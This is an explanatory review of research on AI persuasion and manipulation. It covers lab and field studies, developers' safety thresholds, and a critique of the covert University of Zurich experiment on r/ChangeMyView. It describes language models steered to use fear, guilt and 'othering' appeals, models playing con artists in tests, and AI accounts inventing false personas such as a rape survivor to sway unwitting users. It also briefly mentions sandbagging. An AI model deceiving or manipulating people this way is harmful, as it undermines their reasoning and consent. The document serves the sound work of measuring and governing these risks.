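# Field evidence of AI persuasion and influence outside the laboratory

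## What counts as evidence that AI persuades people in real settings

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what a person believes, prefers or does by communicating with them. The AI is nearly always a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. Persuasion can be honest, as when a chatbot gives a smoker good reasons to quit. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats it as a harmful subset of persuasion. The line is hard to draw in practice, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, notes that researchers disagree about where it lies.

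Campaigns, advertisers, fraudsters and foreign states spend money to change people's minds, and a language model can write for any of them. Some AI developers and regulators have therefore set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they would treat a model as dangerous. But most evidence on AI persuasion comes from experiments with paid participants, and it is far from clear how well the results apply to comment threads or elections.

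### Four things a comment can do

Suppose a town council proposes a tax on sugary drinks. Somebody has a language model write a comment in favour of the tax and posts it under a local news story. Several different things might follow:

- People see the comment. The number who do is its reach.
- Some of them react with a like, a reply or a share. Such reactions are its engagement.
- A reader's opinion of the tax shifts, perhaps from mild opposition to indifference.
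- A reader acts differently: signs a petition for the tax, gives money to the campaign, votes for a councillor who backs it.

Views, reactions, opinions and actions are measured in different ways. Websites record views, but outsiders often cannot see the counts. Anyone can count public reactions. Opinions go unrecorded unless someone asks for them, so researchers have people rate a statement before and after seeing a message. Signatures and donations provide a record of actions.

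People can reach a later step on this list without going through the earlier ones. A resident who always wanted the tax may like a post about it, while another may change sides without responding online. Effects on opinion and action can also differ. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had language models talk with UK adults about real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty, and then gave them the chance to sign. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised the share of people who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the versions of the AI that shifted opinion most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in one experiment and 0.18 in the other, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. These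 correlations are based on only fifteen and eight versions of the AI, so the experiments could have missed a modest link.

Other results from the same experiments support the same conclusion, though. Instructing the model to supply facts about the issue was among the most effective ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight ways to get signatures. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported it. The comment about the drinks tax could therefore lead supporters to sign without changing any opponent's mind.

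### How an experiment isolates an effect

If support for a tax rises in the week after a comment about it appears, the comment may have caused the rise, or a council leaflet may have. The standard way to tell is to choose at random who receives the persuasive message, so that the groups otherwise differ only by chance. The people who do not receive it form the control group, and their answers show what would have happened without it.

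*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) offers a clear example. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. They were randomly assigned to talk with an AI persuader, a human persuader or, in the control group, an AI that chatted about something neutral and non-political. A percentage-point effect is the difference in average agreement between two groups, in points on that scale. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points further than the neutral chat did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

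An average effect of 4.6 points could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a lot, so it doesn't show that 4.6 per cent of people changed sides. Yes-or-no outcomes are easier to interpret. An effect of 19.7 percentage points on petition signing means about twenty extra signatures for every hundred people.

A different sample of participants would have produced a slightly different figure. Researchers express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 repeated studies. The interval for the gap between the AI and the debaters was 3.1 to 6.1 points. It excludes zero, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap. But the interval covers only sampling error, so it doesn't account for how the gap might differ among people who weren't paid to pay attention.

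The measured effect also depends on the control group. Hackenburg and colleagues and Akbulut and colleagues both measured opinions on a 0 to 100 scale, but they compared the chatbot with different things. Hackenburg and colleagues used small talk, so their effects compare persuasion with no persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues, who ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, had their control group read cards that already favoured one side, so their effects show how much more a chatbot persuades than one-sided text. The same chatbot would score lower against the cards than against small talk. The cards also varied in strength, and those on health topics were unusually effective, which may partly explain why the chatbot seemed weakest on health.

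### From tests without people to campaigns without controls

A result has ecological validity if it holds in the setting it is meant to describe. In *Open Platform Field Experiments*, Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) compare the main ways of experimenting on social media. They judge ecological validity by how closely the setting resembles the real platform, whether the measured outcome is the one people care about, and how closely the participants resemble the platform's users. In their own expert scoring, the methods that give researchers the most control have the least ecological validity.

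The tests furthest from real settings involve no people. One model might argue for a drinks tax while another plays a sceptical resident, or a model might grade a comment about the tax. In OpenAI's MakeMePay test, the model being evaluated plays a con artist and tries to persuade a second model to donate money. Researchers control nearly everything in these tests, so they can hold the listener constant, repeat the exchange hundreds of times and try scams that an ethics board would not let them try on the public.

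These tests have no human participants. Manipulation succeeds only if a person changes their view, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, and a simulated listener is only as informative as the simulation is faithful. The tests also disagree with one another. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published tests on the same fifteen models and found an average correlation of just 0.25 between the rankings from the eight reliable tests. Seven different models ranked first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on a third. Refusals explain some of this disagreement. A model that declines to play a swindler scores zero, as does one that tries and fails, so the score mixes the ability to persuade with the willingness to try.

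Online trials test messages on real people, who are paid to take part in a survey. Researchers decide who receives the message, make sure it appears on the screen, and choose what to compare it with. They can measure opinion directly, and sometimes action, but not how people would come across the message outside the trial. Participants in the debater study earned about £12 an hour, and their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues say would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. A resident scrolling past the tax comment isn't paid to read it, and may see angry replies underneath.

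*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies that compared AI with human persuaders. All seven recruited participants from online panels, mostly in the United States. Trials of this type cannot measure how many people a message would reach outside the study, because the researchers pay participants to see it.

Some researchers build mock social networks in which participants scroll, like and share. Participants behave more as they ordinarily would, but they still know they are in a study. A field experiment uses random assignment in a place that people already visit for their own purposes, without being paid to take part. For example, researchers might post AI-written comments under a random selection of news stories about a tax, post nothing under the rest, and compare the discussions. The University of Zurich's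 covert experiment showed AI-written comments to people who were using the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView as they normally would.

Experiments on real platforms have drawbacks. The platform, not the researcher, determines who sees a post. Outsiders can observe only public behaviour, so they miss readers who change their minds silently. Someone may read comments on both treated and untreated stories, which blurs the comparison. People who do not know about an experiment have not consented to it, and telling them would change how they behave. Platform companies can avoid several of these problems because they control the feed and hold the private data, but independent researchers need their permission and seldom get it.

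Observations of real campaigns are the evidence closest to everyday life. AI developers look for accounts that use their models in influence operations, meaning coordinated efforts to sway an audience while hiding who is behind them. They close the accounts and publish what they found. Investigators can count followers, views and replies, and they can grade how far an operation spread on the six-category Breakout Scale. But they don't control the setting, and they have no matching group of people whom the campaign missed. If opinion on the drinks tax moved while fake residents were praising it, investigators could not say how much of the change the fake residents had caused. Their record also includes only the operations that somebody caught.

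### Strong persuaders, small audiences

Evidence from the middle of this range seems to conflict with evidence from its near end. In online trials, AI persuades about as well as people do, or better. A meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues, which pooled studies with 17,422 participants, found practically no difference (0.02 standard deviations in the AI's favour, with a confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093). Its search ended in May 2025, and it covered models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hackenburg and colleagues later tested mostly newer models, with instructions that earlier research had found to work best, and the AI was more persuasive than every class of human persuader they recruited.

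Most of the AI-assisted influence operations that developers have exposed reached almost no audience. AI providers investigating these operations found little evidence that people widely shared the content, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Both can be true because they concern different items on the list. The trials measure opinion, and occasionally action, among people whose attention was guaranteed, while the investigations measure reach and engagement among people who were free to ignore the messages. Influence on a population is roughly the number of people who see a message multiplied by its average effect on each. Suppose the AI-written comment moves its 40 readers 3 points towards the tax, while a clumsier comment by a popular local columnist moves 40,000 readers 1 point. The columnist's comment produces over 300 times as much movement in total.

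Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that high-exposure content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but highly persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, similarly judged that chatbots probably did not yet pose a substantial persuasion threat to democracies, because traditional campaign methods were much easier to scale.

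The form of the message may matter too. In the debater study, the AI wrote replies of nearly 300 words and made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and typing speed, its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. An operation that posts one-line replies across a platform probably loses much of what made the AI persuasive in the trials. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that people outside the laboratory may hear competing views and have more to lose by being wrong.

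This may not last. Hundreds of millions of people now choose to talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, at length and sometimes about politics, while a propagandist's fake account has to compete for that kind of attention. Chen and colleagues expected the risk to grow with chatbot use.

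## Thresholds for dangerous persuasion and the tests behind them

If the risk does grow as more people talk to chatbots, developers need a way to tell when it has become serious. Several have published safety frameworks, which list a few severe dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, and set a capability threshold for each. The developer tests a new model before release and, if it reaches a threshold, adds safeguards or holds it back.

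OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk from December 2023 until April 2025. Google DeepMind added a threshold for manipulation in September 2025, two months after a European code of practice named manipulation as a risk developers should assess. Some of these thresholds concern how persuasive a model is and others how much harm would follow, which affects whether evidence from outside the laboratory could count towards them.

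### OpenAI's four levels

Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI rated models low, medium, high or critical in each of four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. According to The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*, OpenAI could release a model only if it rated medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and could continue developing it only if it rated high or lower. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently written that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence".

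For persuasion, the levels ran roughly as follows:

- **Low:** the model's content is about as persuasive as poor-quality material that already exists.
- **Medium:** it is about as persuasive as typical human writing, such as an average news article.
- **High:** it matches someone who can shift opinion across a whole country. OpenAI's examples were the best political advertisements and opinion pieces by respected world leaders.
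- **Critical:** it can convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest.

The high level was far above medium, and the two didn't measure quite the same thing. A world leader's article changes minds partly because of who wrote it and how many newspapers print it. A model could write an equally good article and, without the name or the newspapers, change few minds. The high level combined the quality of an argument with its reach, so a test of the argument alone could not show whether a model had met it.

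In practice, OpenAI's persuasion ratings stayed at medium. GPT-4o barely reached that rating in August 2024. Its articles were no more persuasive than human-written ones overall, but they did better in three of twelve comparisons. OpenAI rated its voice mode low. The reasoning models o1 and o3-mini were also rated medium over the next few months, as was GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Persuasion therefore never kept an OpenAI model from release under these rules.

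### The offline ChangeMyView test

One of the tests behind those ratings used r/ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. OpenAI described the method in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, for o1 and o3-mini:

1. OpenAI collected real posts from the forum, together with replies that people had written to them.
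2. It showed a post to a model and asked for a reply that would change the poster's mind. The reply never went onto Reddit.
3. Human raters scored the model's replies and the human replies for persuasiveness.
4. OpenAI worked out how often a model's reply scored higher than a randomly chosen human one.

The last figure is a percentile, so a model whose replies beat human replies 85 times out of 100 is at the 85th percentile. OpenAI put GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini between the 80th and 90th percentiles, and said that clear superhuman performance would begin above the 95th.

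Raters in this test judge whether an argument looks persuasive, and no one's opinion has to change. The person who wrote the post never sees the model's reply, and the raters may have no stake in the subject. A reader might admire an argument for raising the voting age and still oppose raising it.

Percentiles also don't show how much better a model's replies are. Suppose raters mark replies from 1 to 5, and nearly every human reply to a post scores between 2.8 and 3.2. A model that always scores 3.3 would be close to the 100th percentile, although its replies are hardly better than the rest. On a post where human replies vary widely, the same percentile would mean a much larger advantage.

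A model's ranking also depends on which humans it is compared with. Forum replies range from careful essays to offhand remarks, so a model can outscore 95% of them without being as persuasive as a professional campaigner. OpenAI judged that o1 did not outperform top human writers. The later experiment with elite debaters used a much harder comparison and measured changes in opinion.

Another percentile scale comes from *Levels of AGI* (2023), in which Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a common way to describe how capable an AI system is. Their scale compares a system with people who have the relevant skill:

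| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than every human |

The University of Zurich team cited this scale when they ranked their AI accounts against the forum's human commenters. It is stricter than OpenAI's line in two ways: "superhuman" means better than everyone, and the comparison must be with skilled adults. A model at the 96th percentile of that group would only be an "expert". Whether regular commenters on a debating forum count as skilled adults is a matter of judgement, which the percentile doesn't settle. Morris and colleagues meant the scale to describe progress. It is not a safety threshold, and reaching a level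 does not oblige anyone to act.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) took effect in April 2025 and tracked three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a risk now had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new relative to what people could already do, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Severe meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

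OpenAI announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would deal with persuasion by other means. It would restrict the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, investigate misuse, including influence operations, and use its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Shyam Krishna, who researches AI policy at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators instead of a core risk category.

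There is a reasonable case for the change. An engineered virus could kill people before anyone understood what had happened, whereas a propaganda campaign usually takes weeks or months, during which opponents can answer it and platforms can remove it. Severe harm from persuasion is also hard to define and hard to attribute to a model. If a wave of AI-written posts precedes a close election, for example, no one can rerun the vote without the posts to see whether they changed the result.

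The old levels were also a poor guide to action. Any competent writing tool reaches the medium level, and the high level described something OpenAI could not observe in its tests. Later tests have hardly solved the problem. Dementaviciute and colleagues found that nine such tests ranked the same models in very different orders. If most propagandists are limited by the audience they can reach, finding and closing their accounts may do more good than measuring how well a model argues.

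In his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) accepted much of the new framework but called OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion the big change he was "definitely not okay with". OpenAI had also left persuasion off its secondary list of research categories, which covered risks it wanted to study before deciding whether to track them, such as sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests). Mowshowitz had regarded the inclusion of persuasion as one of the best things about the 2023 framework, partly because other labs' frameworks lacked it. Anthropic, for example, had acknowledged the risk in its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 but considered the capability too poorly understood to make commitments about.

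The replacements work differently from a threshold. Investigators can act only after misuse has begun and they have noticed it. Rules against political campaigning bind customers, but they do little if a model manipulates people without being asked to. Most importantly, the new arrangement sets no level of persuasiveness at which OpenAI would have to respond, so a model could become ten times as persuasive as o1 without triggering any action under the framework.

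The argument that persuasion works slowly is a good reason for lighter safeguards but a weak one for giving up measurement, because slow harms are easier to correct if someone is tracking them. OpenAI's ratings stopped in early 2025, when its models were a few percentiles below its threshold for superhuman persuasion, so these ratings can't be used to tell when, or whether, later models crossed it.

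### Google DeepMind's harmful manipulation level

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and in September 2025 it announced one for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025). Under the current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" through its interactions with people, and if this would reasonably result in "additional expected harm at severe scale".

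Under this definition, a model that occasionally changes someone's mind is not systematic, and a two-point shift on a survey scale is probably not substantial, though DeepMind sets no number. Changing which snacks people prefer would not be high stakes. DeepMind also requires the harm to be additional to what would happen in a world without generative AI, so a model could reach the level even if rival models could already do the same.

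DeepMind labels the level exploratory and warns that it may change substantially. It also recommends only modest protection against theft of the model, arguing that very burdensome security isn't worthwhile because the harm would unfold relatively slowly and society has ways to defend itself. This is close to the best argument for OpenAI's decision, but DeepMind kept the threshold and concluded that the risk needed a less burdensome response.

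DeepMind also sets an alert threshold somewhat below each critical level, so that a model doesn't reach the critical level unnoticed between assessments. When a model reaches the alert threshold, DeepMind examines it more closely and makes a plan. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test on 610 people in Britain, recruited through the survey platform Prolific. Some talked with a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them and given manipulative techniques it could use. The others read cards with arguments on the topic. On most measures, the chatbot changed beliefs and behaviour more than the cards did.

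Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was not significantly more effective. DeepMind concluded that the results were not near the alert threshold. Its written results do not give the effect size that would have counted as near, so outsiders can't check how far below the threshold the model was.

The newest large model, Gemini 4 Argon, came out in October 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about fifteen pages to harmful manipulation. DeepMind's summary, which thezvi quoted in *Gemini 4 Argon*, says the company cannot rule out that the model, before safeguards are applied, approaches its thresholds for cyberattacks, biological information, and evading human oversight. The summary does not list manipulation among these thresholds, even though DeepMind describes the model as a significant step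 up in its frontier safety domains.

### How DeepMind measures manipulation

The human-participant study by Akbulut and colleagues gives a much fuller account of the method used on Gemini 3 Pro. It distinguishes two kinds of harm from manipulation. The process is harmful because it interferes with a person's reasoning, whether or not it succeeds, and the outcome is harmful if the person ends up believing or doing something against their interests. The researchers therefore measured how often the model attempted manipulation and, separately, how often people changed their beliefs or behavior.

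The study's 10,101 participants made decisions in three domains. Each person either chatted with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges or read one-sided cards, and then had two chances to act on their final view.

| Domain | Decision | Action without money | Action with money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Support or oppose a policy | Sign a petition | Donate part of a bonus to a campaign group |
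| Finance | Divide an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one | Ask to see a financial adviser | Stake part of a bonus on the chosen split |
| Health | Choose between two food supplements | Ask to see a health adviser | Give up part of a bonus for a trial supply |

Participants learned at the end that the campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious. They had believed real money was at stake when they made their choices, so their donations and investments are more informative than survey answers.

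About a third of participants read the cards. Another third talked to a model with explicit steering, which means the researchers gave it a hidden goal and told it to use specific manipulative techniques. The remaining third talked to a model that had the same kind of hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and that was told not to deceive people or invent misinformation. Comparing the two chatbots shows whether telling a model to manipulate makes it more effective.

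To count attempts at manipulation, the researchers had another language model search the policy conversations for eight techniques, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises, invented urgency, and "othering and maligning" (turning people against some other group). They had checked its judgements against more than 5,000 human annotations. At least one technique appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when it was explicitly steered to use them, and in 8.8% when it had a persuasive goal but no such steering.

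They counted how many people moved further in the direction they already leaned or crossed to the other side, and how many took each action. They reported the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20 in 100 card readers signed a petition, their odds of signing would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. If 33 in 100 chatbot users signed, their odds would be about 0.49, and the odds ratio would be roughly 2. A ratio of 1 means that the chatbot did no better than the cards.

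In public policy, both versions of the chatbot beat the cards at strengthening beliefs, reversing them and getting people to sign petitions, but neither significantly increased donations. The version with explicit steering did no better than the other, despite manipulating more than three times as often. Effects were strongest in finance. Both versions led more people to change sides and to invest their bonus, and explicit steering helped only in strengthening beliefs that people already held. In health, explicit steering led more people to change sides, but neither version significantly affected what people did. The version without explicit steering was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs.

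So attempts were a poor predictor of success. Conversations in which the model appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to end in agreement with it, while those in which it maligned other groups were more likely to. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct for the number they tested. Gemini may have appealed to guilt mainly when someone was already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it helped a little.

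Counting the manipulative sentences in a transcript would have missed most of what determined whether people changed their minds, although a developer could easily do it for every new model. Google DeepMind therefore relies mainly on a model's success with human participants to judge whether it is near the critical level.

However, the measure of success counts any change in belief or behaviour, including one that followed from good evidence, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call it persuasive efficacy. An honest model with excellent arguments could score as highly as a dishonest one, so the test measures the power to influence more than harmful manipulation. Results also carried over poorly between countries. Of 24 comparisons between India and one of the Western countries, 22 showed a significant difference. A model that looks safe in a British sample, like the one in the Gemini 3 Pro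 report, might perform differently elsewhere.

### The European code and other developers

The European Union's AI Act regulates the most capable general-purpose models, and its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. The Code lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that signatories must assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. It describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

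Signatories to the Code define their own tiers of risk, mostly in terms of capabilities, and explain which tier they consider unacceptable, so there is no common threshold. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed. OpenAI therefore has to consider manipulation to meet its European commitments, even though its own framework no longer tracks persuasion. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes manipulation, along with weapons and hacking, in its assessment of capabilities open to misuse.

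Article 5 of the AI Act separately bans some manipulative practices. As Akbulut and colleagues point out, the ban applies only to practices that cause significant harm or are likely to. Experiments can't test for such harm directly, because an ethics board would not let researchers inflict it on participants. DeepMind's study uses small losses, such as part of a £3 bonus, as a stand-in. Evidence of significant harm would have to come from real use.

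### Which thresholds a field observation could trigger

Some thresholds depend on what a model can do, and a field experiment could in principle provide evidence that a model has reached them. Others depend on harm or on the number of people affected. No particular event, such as a successful influence operation, automatically triggers any of them.

| Threshold | What it concerns | Role for field evidence |
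|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's levels, 2023 to 2025 | Ability compared with human content; the high level also implies national scale | Could support a rating, but OpenAI relied on tests before release |
| OpenAI's 95th-percentile line | Ability, as judged by raters | None, because the score comes from an offline test |
| OpenAI's approach since April 2025 | Actual misuse | Can lead to enforcement, but there is no threshold to cross |
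| Google DeepMind's critical level | Ability, together with expected severe harm | Can prompt a new assessment or stronger safeguards |
| EU Code of Practice | Capability and risk to large populations or important decision-makers | A serious incident can oblige a signatory to revisit its assessment |
| *Levels of AGI* | Ability compared with skilled people | Can supply a percentile, but no safeguard depends on it |

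DeepMind's framework describes the role of field evidence most explicitly. The company reviews incidents after release and may update its risk assessment in response. Once a model has reached the critical level, DeepMind also considers how often people have tried to misuse such models and how serious the results were. It would need stronger safeguards if there were a record of attempted misuse, and could use weaker ones if there were little or none.

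Even if exposed influence operations have mostly failed to find an audience, this provides little evidence about the ability that DeepMind's threshold describes, so a developer could not infer from it that manipulation is a small risk. Those operations typically use a model to write posts that people then publish under false names. DeepMind's study measured what happens when a person talks directly with a model, and Akbulut and colleagues explicitly exclude the use of models to produce material for influence campaigns. For the same reason, a strong result in DeepMind's test would not mean that a network of fake accounts was about to succeed.

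## The University of Zurich experiment on r/ChangeMyView

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers had language models argue with users of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million members, without telling them. The team had planned the study at the University of Zurich to test people who come across an AI's argument in ordinary life, whom OpenAI's forum test and Google DeepMind's manipulation study both leave out. It reported that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones.

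The experiment became notorious because nobody on the forum had agreed to take part. Its results appear only in a short draft, *Can AI Change Your View?*, which the researchers decided not to publish formally. The draft is good evidence that AI-written comments can persuade some people in a real forum, but much weaker evidence that they do so better than comments written by people.

### How the experiment worked

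When a comment on r/ChangeMyView changes the original poster's view in some respect, the poster can award it a delta. The researchers measured success by the share of comments that received a delta, which they called the persuasive rate.

Each AI comment was the product of six steps:

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with access to web search, screened new posts and threw out any that needed knowledge of events after December 2023.
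2. The team assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions, balancing the groups by topic and reading difficulty.
3. In the personalised condition, a language model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political leaning.
4. One or more models wrote 16 candidate replies.
5. Another model judged the candidates in a knockout tournament.
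6. An account posing as an ordinary user posted the winner after a random delay, typically of about 15 minutes. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B wrote the replies in the generic and personalised conditions. The models received only the post's title and text in the generic condition, and also the guesses about the poster in the personalised condition. The community-aligned condition used a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained further on comments that had won deltas, so that its replies would fit the forum's style.

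The team started with 34 accounts. Ho (2025) reports in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that Reddit shadow-banned 21 of them within two weeks, which hid their comments from everyone else. The other 13 kept posting, together making about 10 to 15 comments a day on a forum that receives about 7,000 a day.

According to the draft, no user suggested that an AI had written the comments, and the researchers took this as a hint that networks of AI accounts could blend into online communities. A Reddit spokesperson told Research Live that the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* doesn't say how. So the experiment is evidence that readers can't easily spot AI comments, but not that a platform can't spot the accounts behind them.

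### The reported results

| Condition | Persuasive rate | 95% confidence interval | Percentile among all users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% | 99th | 98th |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% | 98th | 96th |
| Community-aligned | 9.0% | 5% to 14% | 88th | 75th |
| Human baseline | 2.7% | 2% to 3% | | |

The percentiles compare each condition with individual people. "All users" means everyone who had written at least 30 comments on the forum in the year before the experiment. Experts had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year began.

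Random assignment makes the three AI conditions comparable. The personalised and generic replies came from the same models and differed in the information the models had about the poster, yet their rates were only 1.2 percentage points apart and the intervals overlap almost completely. Guessing a poster's age and politics therefore made little visible difference, but with only about 160 posts in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

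The community-aligned replies did about half as well as the others. Copying the style of past winners may have been a bad strategy, or one retrained model may have been weaker than a mixture of three. The team changed both at once, so either could explain the result.

### Comparing the AI with people

The claim of "three to six times" comes from dividing the AI rates by the human baseline (9.0 / 2.7 = 3.3 and 18.0 / 2.7 = 6.7). But the team did not randomise posts between AI and human persuaders. It assigned every post to one kind of AI or another, and took the human baseline from comments that forum users had written on posts they chose themselves.

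Forum users vary widely in effort, whereas the typical AI comment ran to more than 200 words. The AI also answered only posts that had passed its screening, and it is unclear from the draft whether the human baseline excludes replies to posts about recent news. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, a critique from the University of Melbourne, adds that the team did not control for bots and trolls. Bot and troll comments would have counted as human and probably lowered the baseline.

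Commenting early may also help. A poster is more likely to read the first few replies than the sixtieth, and later replies may repeat arguments the poster has already seen. *I understand your perspective* (2026), a separate study of the forum, covers 13,504 posts on social and political subjects that drew 864,890 comments, or about 64 each. An AI comment posted within the first half-hour would have been ahead of many other comments. The Zurich team reported that its results held up after it controlled for timing, but its draft gives no adjusted rates.

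The size of the AI's advantage depends heavily on which human comments go into the comparison. The researchers' baseline favoured the humans in one respect. They counted only direct replies to a post, which must challenge the post under the forum's rules, and credited a reply with a delta if one appeared anywhere in the discussion beneath it. In the other dataset, 7,254 comments won deltas, or 0.8% of the total. Against that baseline, the Zurich team's personalised AI would have looked about 21 times as persuasive as people.

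The debater study showed that a randomised comparison is possible, at least outside Reddit. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether they were talking to an AI or a person, and disabled copying and pasting so that the human persuaders couldn't easily pass off AI text as their own. The AI moved opinion only about one and a half times as far as the elite debaters did. That ratio isn't directly comparable with a ratio of delta rates, but it suggests that the "six times" figure depends a good deal on which humans the AI was compared with.

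### What the AI comments had going for them

Even with a perfect human control group, it would be hard to say why the AI did well. A judge model chose each comment from 16 drafts, and few people write that many drafts of a reply. The AI could also invent life stories for its accounts. One account claimed to be a survivor of statutory rape, another a trauma counsellor, and a third a former surrogate mother.

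This was partly by design, since the prompts the researchers planned to use banned lying about facts and real events but allowed the model to make up a persona with past experiences. The software developer Simon Willison argued in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the experiment may therefore show only that debaters who can invent personal stories, whether people or machines, beat debaters who can't.

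The experiment is a reasonable test of what someone running a network of fake accounts could have achieved on this forum with the models of 2024, since that person could also easily generate many drafts and invent personas. But it provides poor evidence about whether language models argue better than people, because the researchers gave the models advantages that have little to do with argument.

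### More than half of the posts disappeared

The AI accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the reported rates cover only 478 of them. The team left out the other 583 (55%) because they had since been deleted.

These posts probably weren't a random sample, so leaving them out could bias the estimates as well as make them less precise. Posters with no interest in changing their minds might abandon the discussion and delete their posts, in which case the surviving posts would come disproportionately from people who were open to persuasion. The opposite could happen if people deleted their posts out of embarrassment after losing the argument.

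Including the deleted posts could lower the overall delta rate from about 14.6% to as little as 6.6%. This rough estimate assumes that the three groups were of equal size, with about 159 surviving posts in each, which fits the widths of the published confidence intervals. The rates for each group then imply about 29 deltas for the personalised replies, 27 for the generic ones and 14 for the community-aligned ones, or 70 deltas on 478 posts. The lower figure assumes that the deleted posts yielded no deltas, which leaves 70 deltas on all 1,061 posts.

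It would be unfair to divide 6.6% by the human baseline of 2.7% and conclude that the AI was only 2.4 times as persuasive. People commented on posts that later disappeared as well, and if the baseline leaves out those comments, it needs the same correction. The size of the correction depends on how many human comments the deleted posts had attracted:

| Share of human comments on deleted posts | Corrected human rate | Corrected AI rate | AI rate divided by human rate |
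|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.7% | 6.6% | 2.4 |
| 20% | 2.2% | 6.6% | 3.1 |
| 55% | 1.2% | 6.6% | 5.4 |

All three rows are based on the assumption that nobody, human or AI, earned a delta on a deleted post. In the last row, deleted posts account for the same share of human comments as of AI comments, so the correction cancels out and the ratio is unchanged. The true share of human comments was probably lower, because the AI commented soon after each post went up, while people kept adding comments over time. A post deleted early would have received its AI comment but missed most of its human ones.

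The AI stays ahead in every row, so the deletions alone don't overturn the finding, but they make its size very uncertain. They also weaken the comparison between the AI conditions, because if one kind of reply made people more likely to delete their posts, the remaining groups would no longer be comparable. The draft does not break down deletions by condition.

### Counts that don't match

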